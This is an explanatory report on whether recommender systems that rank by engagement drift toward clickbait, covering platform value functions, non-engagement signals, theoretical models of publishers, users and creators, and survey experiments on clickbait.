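# Whether recommender systems that optimise engagement drift toward clickbait, and how designers prevent it

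## What recommender systems optimise and what counts as clickbait

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user, such as videos on YouTube, posts on Instagram, films on Netflix or lessons in a learning app. Nobody can look through everything on a large service, so the order of items strongly affects what people see. Most large platforms rank items mainly by predicted engagement, meaning the actions a user takes on an item, such as a click, a like, a comment or a minute watched. Critics often argue that this rewards content that attracts attention without serving the user, and that recommendations get worse as a result.

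Drift is a decline over time in the quality of what a system recommends, so a feed that stays equally poor for years has not drifted. Nobody can establish drift without knowing what the software computes, what the company is trying to increase, and which items count as clickbait.

### How a ranked list comes about

When a user opens the app, the system gathers a candidate pool, the set of items it may show. X's pool combines posts from accounts the user follows with posts that a retrieval model finds across the rest of the platform, according to the description X published with its code in early 2026. A prediction model then estimates how likely the user is to like each candidate, reply to it and so on. A value function combines these predictions into one score, and the user sees the items in descending order of score.

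Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Baseline and Incremental*, set out the core of Instagram's value function as a weighted sum:

s(c) = w₁p₁(c) + w₂p₂(c) + w₃p₃(c) + …

Here c is a candidate post, each p is a prediction about it (such as the probability of a like or the expected seconds of viewing), and each w is the weight on that prediction. The late ranking stage scores a few hundred candidates per request. Because the value function is a formula and not a trained model, engineers can add or remove a term in hours. Formulas in use are more complicated than this equation. Cunningham (2023), in *Ranking by Engagement*, describes hundreds of further adjustments, such as those for media type, suspected spam, or too many similar posts in one feed.

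A hypothetical example shows how much the weights matter. Two videos about the same metal compete for the top place, one with a teasing title and one with a plain title. One in five people shown the teasing title click it, and they watch for two minutes on average, or 0.4 minutes per showing. Fewer people click the plain title, but those who do watch for ten minutes.

| Video | Chance of a click | Minutes watched per showing | Score with click weight 10, minute weight 1 | Score with click weight 2, minute weight 2 |
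|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You won't believe what this metal does in your hand" | 0.20 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| "Why gallium melts at 30 °C" | 0.08 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.76 |

The video with the teasing title ranks first when the formula gives clicks a heavy weight, but the plainly titled video overtakes it as weight shifts from clicks to minutes watched, even though the videos and the audience stay the same. The order changes when a click counts as much as about 3.3 minutes of watching, and somebody at the company has to decide whether a click should count for more or less than that. YouTube made this kind of change in 2012. Clicks and minutes watched are both forms of engagement, though, and neither formula measures whether the viewer was glad to have watched.

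*X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) relayed a Business Insider reading of X's code as it stood in August 2026, which gave about 20 points for copying a post's link, 5 for a reply, 4 for a follow, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post on the same code, explains that each weight multiplies the predicted probability that one viewer will take that action, and that rare actions need large weights to register at all. The weights therefore don't imply that one copied link cancels out forty likes. If a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.1% chance of copying its link, the like adds 0.025 to the score and the link only 0.02.

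According to Cunningham, the best predictors of whether a user will engage with an item are often the user's past rate of engagement with similar items and other people's past rate of engagement with that item. On Instagram, Chen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.69 between the predicted chance of a like and the viewer's historical like rate, so a good part of that prediction reflects how often the viewer likes posts in general.

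### Six signals and four levels of objective

Platforms can measure more than engagement. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) sorts the available signals into six kinds. The paper reports on a day-long workshop with 18 participants from seven large platforms, three universities and a research institute.

| Signal | What it records | Examples |
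|---|---|---|
| Retention | How often a user chooses to come back | Sessions, daily active users |
| Engagement | An action by a user on an item | Click, like, comment, watch time |
| Quality metric | A score for an item, whoever is viewing it, that is meant to say how good or bad it is | Spam score, informativeness score |
| Item-level survey | A user's answer about one specific item | "Is this item worth your time?" |
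| User-level survey | A user's answer about the service or their experience as a whole | Satisfaction with today's visit |
| User control | A setting by which the user changes what appears later | Follow, block, "see less like this" |

The boundaries are less clear than they look in the table. A like resembles a control, but Cunningham and colleagues count it as engagement because other users can see it and it does not directly set what appears next. Engagement also covers different kinds of behaviour. Workshop participants reported that longer and more effortful actions tend to contribute more to retention than quick ones. However, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, a commentary on the formula Twitter released in 2023, warns that rewarding passive signals such as pausing over a post will amplify "trashy content that people can't help rubbernecking".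 Both can be true, because time spent may predict return visits on average and still favour particular items that people would never endorse.

The same measure can also serve as a goal in quite different places, which is why "the platform maximises engagement" is such a slippery sentence. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels:

- The company goal is a headline figure such as daily active users or revenue.
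- A team goal typically covers six to twelve months. The company measures it against a holdout, a group of users who do not receive the team's changes.
- A launch test decides whether a single change ships, and usually runs for one or two weeks.
- The value function ranks the items, using predictions such as the probability of a click.

The levels can diverge widely, as they do at Instagram. Engineers there tune the weights toward a few company-wide metrics, but they approve each new term on the metric it was meant to move, provided that guardrail metrics don't fall beyond a set limit. One term promotes recommended posts that would lead a viewer to ask for more of the same. Engineers shipped it because it raised the "interested ratio" for posts from accounts the viewer does not follow by 0.63%, even though it reduced time spent in the feed by 0.118%. They shipped another because it raised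 impressions by 0.665%, though sessions stayed flat. Launch tests are also weak evidence of a change's long-term effects. Chen and colleagues describe a term that was launched after it raised sessions by 0.066%, but they could no longer detect the gain after eight weeks of retuning around it.

Cunningham writes that executives care most about long-run retention and would give up a good deal of engagement to get it, but that teams often receive short-term engagement targets because those are easier to measure. The people who set the recommender's weights can therefore be maximising engagement even when the company's leaders have a different goal.

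Some companies now also build the longer-term goal into model training. *GenRec* (2026), a paper on Netflix's ranking model, describes giving more weight to training examples that tend to precede return visits or wider exploration of the catalogue. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) report a similar method at Pinterest in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*. Both methods still use behaviour as a proxy, or measurable substitute, for long-term value, which is hard to measure. In this data, a member who returns out of habit may look much like one who returns because the last film was good.

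### What counts as clickbait

Clickbait is a title, thumbnail or item designed to win clicks by withholding or exaggerating what the content delivers. *An Interpretable Benchmark for Clickbait Detection and Tactic Attribution* (2025) illustrates withholding with two invented headlines. The plain one is "Mayor John Doe Resigns Amid Scandal", and the clickbait version, "You will Never Guess Who Just Resigned in Disgrace", leaves out the main news, which is who resigned.

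Researchers disagree about exactly what counts as clickbait. Mordecki, Moncecchi and Couto (2025), in *Te Ahorré Un Click*, argue for a narrower definition than the one above, in which clickbait deliberately omits information to create a curiosity gap, and exaggeration counts only if it creates such a gap. Because annotators can't know a headline writer's intentions, they were asked whether a teaser left out something that its usual readers could not supply from context. By this test, "A golfer tested positive for coronavirus during the PGA Tour tournament" was not clickbait in June 2020, when a first case was news in itself, but "A Real Madrid player tested positive" was clickbait before a match that November, because by then readers wanted to know which player. Using rules like these, three annotators labelling Spanish-language news tweets reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.825, where 1 is perfect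 agreement and 0 is chance. Earlier studies with yes-or-no labels had reported values between 0.36 and 0.73.

The narrow definition is easier to apply consistently, but the broader one is closer to what platforms act on. According to Cunningham, for example, Facebook demotes both titles that withhold information and titles that exaggerate it.

On either definition, clickbait need not disappoint readers. Mordecki and colleagues cite a headline inviting readers to find out the day's unofficial dollar rate in Argentina, above an article that gives it as 145 pesos. Such cases make it harder to detect clickbait from watch time or reading time. A reader who gets the number and leaves after five seconds may be satisfied, while a padded article with the number at the bottom would hold the same reader for longer.

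Clickbait also differs from false, popular and toxic content, though it often appears alongside them. A false story can state its whole claim in the headline. Popular content may simply be interesting. Mordecki and colleagues do not count "Crocodile ate two sharks on an australian beach" as clickbait, since the headline tells the whole story. Toxic content, such as abuse or hate speech, is objectionable because of what it contains, not how it is advertised, so a post that contains exactly the insult readers were led to expect is toxic but not clickbait. The two categories overlap in rage bait, which *Click it or Leave it* (2026) describes as content that triggers outrage to drive engagement.

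Cunningham reports that showing users less low-quality content, including clickbait, tends to help retention, while showing them less of what he calls sensitive content (nudity, abuse, extreme partisanship) often hurts it. A platform therefore has a business reason to reduce clickbait that it may not have for reducing abuse. A rise in angry posts is also poor evidence of a rise in clickbait.

### Three routes to drift

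A ranker can lower quality simply by selecting the catchier items from a pool that never changes. The items shown would score worse for clickbait than the pool, and this gap would appear as soon as the new weights took effect and then hold steady. A steady gap means quality is lower but not drifting. Quality would drift if someone kept raising the weight on clicks or, less visibly, if the predictions improved. Cunningham notes that a better classifier leaves the average prediction unchanged but spreads the predictions further apart. Where engagement and quality conflict, each more accurate model would then pick more extreme items, even if its goal stayed the same.

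To measure how engagement relates to quality, an analyst needs data on all available posts, including those the ranker didn't show. If the two are unrelated across all posts but the ranker penalises low quality, the low-quality posts that still appear will be the unusually engaging ones. Anyone who studies only the posts people saw will then find a negative relationship between engagement and quality that the ranker itself produced.

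Retraining can also push a recommender toward clickbait, because the ranker learns from clicks that its own choices brought about. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a literature review, explains that only recommended items receive feedback, and adding that feedback to the training data amplifies the existing skew. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that on Instagram an item's measured popularity is partly a product of the ranker. A catchy video that gets early exposure collects clicks, which raise its predicted appeal, while a slower video of equal merit isn't shown enough to build a similar record. If retraining is responsible, the gap between the two kinds of video should widen with each round, even when the pool and the weights stay fixed. The cleanest test would be to give two random groups of users the same pool, freeze the model for one group, and keep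 retraining it for the other on that group's own clicks.

The loop magnifies whatever gained an early advantage, whether or not it is clickbait. It may even correct itself if disappointed users stop clicking and the model learns from that. But some disappointed users leave altogether. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) includes a simulation in which only interested users stay on the platform, so the remaining audience becomes less and less representative. Average satisfaction among active users could therefore stay steady because dissatisfied users have left, and analysts would do better to follow a fixed group that includes them.

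Creators can also change what they make. If teasing titles earn more views, some creators will write more of them, and others will give up or go elsewhere. The share of clickbait among new uploads would then rise before any ranking takes place, so even users with chronological feeds would see more of it. The best evidence would come from tracking the same creators before and after a change in the recommender's weights.

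Ordinary experiments can barely detect this effect. When a platform tests a new ranker on half its users, both halves see items from the same creators, so if those creators turn to clickbait, both feeds get worse together and the comparison shows little or no difference. Cunningham and colleagues note the same limitation in the long-running tests of chronological feeds, which measured effects on viewers but not on creators. A null result in a user-level test therefore doesn't rule out that the ranker leads creators to make more clickbait.

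### What a recommender that teaches is for

An entertainment service can reasonably argue that a person who watches to the end and comes back the next day got what they came for. Cunningham accepts that immediate reactions are a fair guide to jokes and pictures, which people can judge on the spot, but thinks they are a poor guide to factual claims, because people can't tell whether a claim is true when they click. Even more of a lesson's quality is hidden, because learners don't yet know the subject well enough to judge how well it is being taught.

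An educational recommender is meant to produce mastery, which is a learner's demonstrated level on a stated learning outcome, measured by assessment. None of the six signals measures it. One person may understand the gallium video's explanation in three minutes and leave, while another watches all ten minutes and remains confused, yet watch time scores the confused viewer higher. Retention has the same flaw because it counts a learner who reaches the goal and stops coming as a loss. A survey records only whether the learner believes the lesson helped. Even a good quality metric is not enough, because it gives a lesson the same score for everybody, and the right next lesson depends on what each learner can already do.

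Engagement still matters when a system recommends lessons, because learners can't learn from a lesson they don't open. But a system that optimises for engagement can increase it by recommending easy or familiar lessons, which may not improve the learner's next test score.

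## Theoretical models of why ranking by engagement can reward clickbait

Clickbait would fade by itself if disappointed people stopped clicking on it and the recommender learned from that. Theorists have found several reasons this may not happen. Readers may be unable to tell honest headlines from dishonest ones, or they may keep watching against their wishes. Creators may also add as much clickbait to good content as people will put up with.

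### Honest and dishonest publishers

In Cunningham's model, publishers choose from a stock of possible headlines that vary in how clickable they are and may be true or false. Honest publishers pick the most clickable true ones, while dishonest publishers pick the most clickable ones regardless of truth. The most clickable headlines in circulation are therefore false more often than the average headline.

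Readers should learn from misleading headlines, and in Cunningham's formal model they do. Each reader sees one headline with appeal s. The article is worth s to the reader if its publisher is honest, and nothing otherwise. The reader can't tell whether the publisher is honest, but knows how often headlines with that much appeal turn out to be false, and is more likely to click when the article's expected worth is higher.

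Dishonest publishers can give a headline any appeal they like, so they choose whatever brings the most clicks. If headlines with an appeal of 8 drew more clicks than headlines with an appeal of 6, dishonest publishers would all write 8s. Readers would come to distrust the 8s and click on them less. The market settles only when every level of appeal that dishonest publishers use has the same click rate. In that equilibrium there is a threshold κ, and above it

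f_D(s) = f_H(s) × (s − κ)/κ

where f_H(s) and f_D(s) are the amounts of honest and dishonest headlines with appeal s. The share of true headlines at that level works out at κ/s, so a click is worth s × κ/s = κ on average, however sensational the headline. Below the threshold every headline is true.

For example, if the appeal of honest headlines is spread evenly from 0 to 10 and there is one dishonest headline for every four honest ones, the threshold is 5.

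| Appeal of the headline | Share that are false | Expected worth of a click |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 7.5 | 1/3 | 5 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 5 |

A fifth of all headlines are false, compared with a third of those above the threshold. Readers in this model are exactly as sceptical as the evidence warrants, yet they click on the most sensational headlines, at 10, as often as on the plausible ones at 5. Half of the headlines at 10 are true and lead to the best articles available, so a reader who refused to click on any of them would also lose out.

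The formal version has no recommender. If a platform added one that ranked by click rate, it would favour the headlines above 5, a third of which are false, over the headlines below 5, all of which are true. Readers would still gain, because a click above the threshold is worth 5 and a click below it is worth less. Cunningham also concludes that ranking by engagement makes the service more valuable to readers but its content less true, and that removing false stories would make the service more valuable still. A platform that compares its engagement-ranked feed only with an unranked one could therefore find that users prefer the ranked feed, without learning how much removing false stories would improve it.

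The model concerns false headlines, but it applies equally well to any title that promises something the article doesn't deliver. It fits titles that withhold information less well, since a title such as "You will never guess who resigned" makes no claim that could be false.

The model's weakest assumption is that publishers have no reputation. Its readers know how common dishonesty is at each level of appeal, but they never recognise a publisher that has let them down. Cunningham observes that newspapers avoid the headlines that would sell the most copies today because they would hurt later sales. The model should therefore describe a feed of unfamiliar sources better than a feed of accounts the user chose to follow.

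### The impulsive self and the reflective self

In Cunningham's model, readers click because they reasonably hope the article is good. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, consider people who keep going even though they would rather stop. They compare such a person to a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A host who concludes that the guest loves chips will refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping somebody will move it out of reach.

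In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, each user has an impulsive self (system 1), which reacts only to the current item, and a reflective self (system 2), which looks ahead. They treat the reflective self's preferences as what the person actually wants. The platform's goal is to make users happy, but it observes only how long they stay and assumes that longer sessions mean happier users.

Four quantities determine what happens:

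- Value (v) is the average worth of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- Span (q) is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- Moreishness (p) is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self, which then goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to leave.
- The outside option (W) is what the user could have gained elsewhere in the time that one item takes.

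A session has two phases. The reflective self enjoys the first, which lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average and brings a net gain of v − W per item. After that it has had enough, but the user can't leave until the impulsive self lets go. This second phase lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of them costs the user W for nothing in return. Adding the phases together gives:

expected items per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

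expected net utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the expected utility is negative, the reflective self foresees this and doesn't open the app at all.

The following invented values, with W set to 1, show why a longer session is so hard to interpret.

| Content | Value | Span | Moreishness | Items per session | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
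| Greater span | 3 | 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Greater moreishness | 3 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 4 | 2 |
| Padded | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Extreme moreishness | 3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 0 |

Either greater span or greater moreishness doubles the session from two items to four. The increase in span doubles the user's utility, while the increase in moreishness halves it. A platform that measures only session length can't distinguish between the two changes.

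Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the most engaging content can differ from the content that is best for the user for only two reasons. Either the engaging content is more moreish, or it has greater span but lower value, like the padded content in the table. Padding harms users even when they don't act on impulse. The paper's example is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough, which is a danger for a learning app that measures engagement in minutes.

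If moreishness is the only thing a platform can change, engagement rises as users become worse off, peaking when their utility reaches zero, at a moreishness of 0.8 in this example. Beyond that point, users quit abruptly, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey". This result assumes that users accurately predict how a typical visit will go. Users who underestimate how moreish the content is would keep returning to a service that makes them worse off.

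Moreishness isn't always bad, though, because content that appeals to impulse is often more enjoyable on reflection too. Suppose the value of the starting content rises by 2 as moreishness goes from 0 to 1. Utility then climbs from 4 to 5 as moreishness rises to 0.5, and falls after that. Engagement keeps rising until moreishness reaches about 0.88, where users watch nine or ten items per session and gain nothing.

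Maximising engagement does little harm when the content is not very moreish and its average value varies little. Suppose that moreishness never exceeds a, and that the average value of the content stays within b of some typical value v₀. The user's loss from maximising engagement is then at most 2b times the length of the ideal session, plus a(v₀ + b)/(1 − a). If all content has a value of 3 and moreishness never exceeds 0.1, the loss is at most a third of a unit. Whether engagement is a good target therefore depends on the content the platform offers. Kleinberg and colleagues compare the favourable case to salad and the unfavourable one to junk food.

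In the basic version of the model, a feed plays one item after another, so users don't choose items by their titles. A variant introduces clickbait by letting the user pick from a menu of recommendations, where a thumbnail or title can trigger the impulsive self. The user scans the menu in random order and takes the first item that appeals to impulse. The reflective self chooses only if no item does. If each preview has a one in ten chance of triggering an impulsive choice, a menu of ten items triggers one 65% of the time. The menu length that maximises engagement therefore tends to be longer than the one that is best for the user, but not always, because a longer menu can also make users choosier about staying.

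Session length alone can't reveal the cause, but other behaviour can help. If sessions get longer while fewer people visit, the content has probably become more moreish. A suggested break gives the reflective self a chance to leave, so if many users leave right after breaks, that also points to moreishness. And if autoplay increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish.

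### A game between creators

In the two-selves model, the platform chooses from existing content. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) examines what creators will make once they know that recommendations are based on engagement.

Each creator in their game makes one item, which has a level of quality and a level of gaming. Quality is effort that benefits users, such as checking facts. Gaming covers tricks that raise engagement at the user's expense, such as a sensational thumbnail or an offensive turn of phrase. One item can have plenty of both. The game has four stages:

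1. All creators choose their levels of quality and gaming at the same time, and pay the cost.
2. A user arrives, who has some degree of tolerance for gaming.
3. The platform sets aside every item that would give this user negative utility, and recommends the most engaging of the rest.
4. The user consumes the item as long as its utility isn't negative, and its creator earns a fixed reward.

Zero utility stands for whatever the user could do instead, so an item with negative utility is one the user would skip. In the simplest version of the model, everything is linear:

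engagement = quality + gaming

utility = quality − gaming/t + α

cost = quality + γ × gaming

Here t is the user's tolerance, α is the worth of an item made with no effort, and γ is the effort a unit of gaming takes relative to a unit of quality. Immorlica and colleagues assume that γ is at least 0 and less than 1, so raising engagement always takes less effort through gaming than through quality.

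Take a user with t = 1 and α = 0, so that utility is simply quality minus gaming, and three invented items.

| Item | Quality | Gaming | Engagement score | Utility | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | Loses to B |
| B | 4 | 3 | 7 | 1 | Wins the recommendation |
| C | 1 | 8 | 9 | −7 | The user would skip it |

Item A is the best for the user, but item B beats it with three more units of gaming. Item C has the highest score but can't win, because its quality is far too low to make up for its gaming.

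In this model, an item's score is its quality plus its gaming, such as clickbait, and the user skips any item with more gaming than quality. An item with a quality of 5 can therefore score up to 10, while an item with a quality of 4 can score only 8. A creator who adds less gaming than the item's quality allows will lose to one who adds the full amount. In equilibrium, every item that competes for this user has as much gaming as its quality allows, so the best content also has the most clickbait.

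Immorlica and colleagues prove that quality and gaming rise together when users are identical and gaming has some cost. When users differ in how much gaming they tolerate, the two still rise together among the items aimed at any one group, but not necessarily across the whole platform.

No single item can be a stable choice for every creator. If one always made an item with a quality of 4, a rival could make a slightly better one and win every time. The two would keep raising quality until the effort needed to win cancelled out the benefit, and the loser would then do better to make no effort. In equilibrium, each creator therefore picks a quality level at random, from a distribution that gives the others no reason to change theirs.

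Suppose two creators compete for a recommendation worth 9 units to each of them, and gaming is free. Each then picks a quality uniformly at random between 0 and 9 and adds an equal amount of gaming. An item of quality x wins with probability x/9, so it earns x on average, which equals its cost. The user sees the better of the two items, whose quality averages 6.

### Costlier gaming, random recommendations and lost engagement

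Immorlica and colleagues prove that for identical users in the linear model, the average quality of what people consume falls as gaming becomes harder (as γ rises). The same invented example shows why.

| Ranking rule | Cost of a unit of gaming | Average quality consumed | Average gaming consumed | Average engagement | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
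| Engagement | 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Quality | any | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

When a unit of gaming costs 0.5 rather than nothing, it still raises the score at a lower cost than quality does, so creators keep using as much as users will accept. That is one unit of gaming for each unit of quality, and the pair now costs 1.5 instead of 1. Because the prize is still worth 9, creators can produce at most 6 units of quality without making a loss, down from 9, and average quality falls from 6 to 4.

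Immorlica and colleagues suggest that platforms could raise quality by publishing their ranking formulas, because creators would then spend less effort working out how to game them. This recommendation goes too far, because higher quality does not always benefit users. When gaming takes no effort, users in the example gain nothing from the extra quality, since it comes with an equal amount of extra gaming and their utility stays at zero. Quality and user welfare can even move in opposite directions. If an item made with no effort is worth 3, increasing the effort needed for gaming from 0 to 0.5 cuts average quality from 6 to about 3 but raises average utility slightly, from 0 to 0.03.

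The result also depends on gaming being easier for creators than improving quality, and the theorem covers only this case (γ < 1). If the platform in the example raised γ above 1, creators would stop gaming and compete on quality, which would bring both average quality and average utility back up to 6. A weak penalty on clickbait may therefore do little good while a strong one does a great deal.

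A feed ranked by engagement can also be worse for users than random recommendations. Suppose again that an item made with no effort has a worth (α) of 3, as a friend's holiday photo might. If the platform recommends at random, creators have no reason to work on either quality or gaming, and users get a utility of 3. If it ranks by engagement and gaming takes no effort, creators add gaming until users' utility falls to zero. Immorlica and colleagues prove that for identical users, engagement ranking is strictly worse than random recommendation whenever α is positive. When α is zero or negative, both give users zero utility.

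Random recommendation has an advantage over engagement ranking only if content that took no effort can still be worth seeing. That may be true of a photo, but it probably isn't true of a chemistry lesson, so the advantage may not extend to teaching. Even for entertainment, either method can do better when users differ in their tolerance for clickbait. In a version of the game based on watch time, Immorlica and colleagues construct cases with two groups of users in which engagement ranking beats random recommendation, and others in which it does worse.

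Perhaps the most surprising theorem is that ranking by engagement can produce less engagement than ranking by quality. This is impossible on a fixed set of items, since ranking by engagement picks the most engaging item that the user will accept. It can happen because creators decide what to make. When users vary widely in how much gaming they tolerate, an item with enough gaming to win over tolerant users puts off everyone else, so each creator has to aim at one group. With N groups, a creator can expect to win only about one user in N. As N grows, creators therefore invest less, quality shrinks towards zero, and engagement falls as a result. Ranking by quality keeps all the creators competing for the same users.

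The proof covers a specially constructed case with two creators, gaming that is free for creators, and many well-separated groups of users, though numerical estimates suggest that two groups may be enough. When users are identical, the result reverses, and engagement ranking always produces at least as much engagement as quality ranking (12 or 8 against 6 in the table above). The theorem therefore gives a platform that cares only about engagement a reason to test quality ranking on its own users, but it doesn't establish which ranking would produce more engagement there.

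### The check on Twitter data

Immorlica and colleagues looked for the predicted link between quality and gaming in survey data from an audit of Twitter's ranking, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023). They report 1,730 participants, while the audit reports 806 users. People could take part once in each of the audit's four waves, which may explain the difference.

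Participants had rated how angry each tweet's author seemed, from 0 to 4. Immorlica and colleagues used this rating to measure gaming and the number of likes to measure quality. They then calculated rank correlations between the two, separately for tweets from the engagement-ranked feed and the chronological feed.

| Tweets | Engagement-ranked feed | Chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.131 | 0.086 |
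| Political | 0.092 | 0.138 |
| Not political | 0.048 | 0.004 |

All six correlations are positive, and all but the last are statistically significant. They are also weak, which Immorlica and colleagues suggest may be because people use the anger scale differently. In the engagement-ranked feed, the correlation is higher for all tweets together than for political or other tweets alone, so part of the overall correlation probably reflects a difference between the two kinds.

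The bigger problem is that the check uses likes to measure quality, but likes are a form of engagement, which gaming is supposed to increase. If angry tweets attract likes because they are angry, the data would show the same positive correlation even if the tweets' quality were average or worse. The result is therefore consistent with the theory but does very little to confirm it. In a better test, independent raters would judge the quality of the content without seeing its title or like count, and researchers would compare those scores with a separate measure of clickbait.

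### What happens when users can't see the trick coming

Immorlica and colleagues assume that users know an item's utility before they consume it, which they acknowledge is a simplification. It is a large one for clickbait, because a title that withholds or exaggerates works by preventing people from judging the content in advance. When they apply the model to clicks on YouTube, they instead take negative utility to mean that a user quits the platform, not that the user skips the video. Quitting is a much weaker check on any single creator than skipping, because the creator has already received the click and the whole platform loses the user.

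Even people who know what they are getting may choose it anyway. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, give every item two scores for each user: enrichment, which is its real worth to that user, and temptation, which is its immediate pull. The user picks whichever option has the highest value of

λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

where λ is between 0 and 1, and the options include something to do away from the platform. Item C from the creator game shows what a difference this makes. Let its utility of −7 stand for enrichment and its gaming of 8 for temptation, and let the alternative score zero on both. A user with λ = 0.3 gives item C a score of 0.3 × (−7) + 0.7 × 8 = 3.5 and consumes it. In fact any user with λ below about 0.53 would do so.

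This undermines the reason quality and gaming rise together. Creators in the game invest in quality because users would otherwise skip their items. If users take item C anyway, a platform that uses predicted clicks to screen out unwanted items will let it through, and it will win with almost no quality. The creator game therefore probably overestimates the quality of clickbait that people can't detect or resist. Its prediction fits better where the gaming is obvious and merely annoying, as with a garish thumbnail on a video from a channel the viewer already trusts.

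Recommending only the most enriching items wouldn't solve the problem either, because users may not choose them. One of the three researchers behind the temptation model ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* as his first DVD from Netflix and returned it unwatched four months later. The researchers propose recommending the item that adds the most enrichment after accounting for the chance that the user will choose it. In simulations and on film ratings from the MovieLens dataset, this method outperformed those that ignore temptation. For a student who is putting off exam revision, the best recommendation in their model may be something dull or nothing.

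The creator game also compares engagement ranking with ranking by a platform that can observe quality directly. Immorlica and colleagues call this benchmark idealised because platforms often can't identify quality from the data they have. They suggest that occasional user feedback could support a rougher version, but their theorems don't establish how accurate that feedback would need to be. If creators could also game the quality measure, the advantage of ranking by quality would shrink or disappear. The game's assumptions also favour engagement ranking, since the platform knows each user's tolerance and never recommends an item that the user would regret.

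### Which results show drift

Most of these results describe a bad equilibrium, not a continuing drift toward clickbait. In Cunningham's model, the share of false headlines stays constant once readers and publishers have adjusted to each other. In the creator game, each creator acts only once, and the theorems compare outcomes under different ranking rules or different costs of gaming. If a platform switched from ranking by quality to ranking by engagement, its content would get worse only until creators had finished adapting.

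The two-selves model comes closer to describing drift. If a platform raises engagement in small steps, and moreish content is the easiest way to do it, each step leaves users worse off until they quit. But if the extra engagement comes from greater span, each step leaves users better off, and the formulas don't determine which of these a platform will find first. Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that users don't change, so the model can't show habits building up over months of use.

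*Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems* (Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues, 2023) models a repeated game in which quality declines over time. In each round, the platform recommends one creator based on past performance, before it knows anything about the creator's new item. Effort today therefore benefits creators only through later recommendations, which they value less the further off they are. Hu and colleagues study two standard learning algorithms that adjust less to each new item as their records grow longer, so creators have less and less reason to work on new items.

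Hu and colleagues prove an upper limit on creators' effort in any equilibrium, and with a typical learning schedule this limit falls towards zero. If the cost of effort rises with its square, the limit is about ten times lower in round 10,000 than in round 100 when the algorithm gets feedback on every creator's item after each round, and about three times lower when it gets feedback only on the recommended item. They also show that an algorithm that punishes creators for low effort can keep effort from fading.

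Quality declines in this game because the algorithm responds too slowly, not because creators turn to clickbait, as they have no gaming tricks to use. Because the platform already learns from what users actually gain, switching from clicks to a perfect measure of satisfaction would not prevent the decline. Creators in the game also plan all their items at the start, whereas real ones can react when their views suddenly fall.

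In *An attention economy model of co-evolution between content quality and audience selectivity*, Chujyo, Okada and colleagues (2026) model creators and audiences who both adapt. Creators put either high or low effort into their content and earn the same amount per view either way. Audience members either make the effort to look for good content or watch whatever comes up. On each side, the more successful strategy gradually becomes more common.

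Whether quality survives depends on whether being selective is worth the effort. Let m be the number of items, σ the fraction a person has time for, g the extra benefit of a good item over a poor one, and c the effort of being selective. If mσ(1 − σ)g is less than c, quality collapses from any starting point. Fewer people look for good content, so fewer creators make it, until nobody does either. Paying creators more per view doesn't change this condition. With 20 items, time for half of them and g = 1, mσ(1 − σ)g is 5, so quality collapses if c is 10.

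If the extra benefit is 3 and the cost is 2, good content can survive. For one case that Chujyo and colleagues simulate with these values, the formulas give a stable mix in which about 93% of creators make an effort, though only about 4% of the audience is selective. The system approaches this mix in shrinking waves, because more people become selective when poor content spreads, which makes effort worthwhile again. A few months of falling quality could therefore be the start of a collapse or a dip in a self-correcting cycle, and only a longer record would show which. Collapse is still possible with these values if good content and selective viewers are both too rare at the start.

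This model does not include ranking, but Chujyo and colleagues suggest that a good recommender could prevent collapse by making worthwhile content easier to find. A recommender that puts clickbait first would presumably make collapse more likely, because people would have to look harder for good content.

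## Experiments on whether people click on clickbait

Engagement ranking can reward clickbait only if clickbait gets engagement. The theoretical models assume that it does, but the experimental evidence is mixed. When researchers ask people how they would respond to clickbait, most say they would ignore it. Field experiments, which record what readers actually do, suggest that catchy wording attracts clicks, though the best-known ones mostly compare one catchy headline with another.

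### What people say they would do

In *The clickbait paradox*, published in PLOS ONE in November 2026, the psychologist Santosh Vijaykumar showed 203 adults mock social media posts. Each was written in either a clickbait or a plain style, and was either true or false. Participants rated how likely they were to like, comment on or share each post, and how truthful and credible it seemed.

Participants said they were unlikely to engage with any of the posts, especially those in a clickbait style. They were also less willing to engage with false posts, although no less willing to share them. Clickbait styling made posts seem less truthful and credible, and it reduced trust in accurate posts more than in false ones. This may be partly because readers already doubted the false posts, which left less trust to lose.

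That price need not be fewer clicks, though. In Cunningham's model, readers keep clicking on headlines that they rightly distrust.

The average drop in engagement came mainly from participants with higher news media literacy, the ability to judge news critically. Those with lower media literacy were more likely to find clickbait credible. A personalised recommender could learn to stop showing clickbait to the first group but keep showing it to the second.

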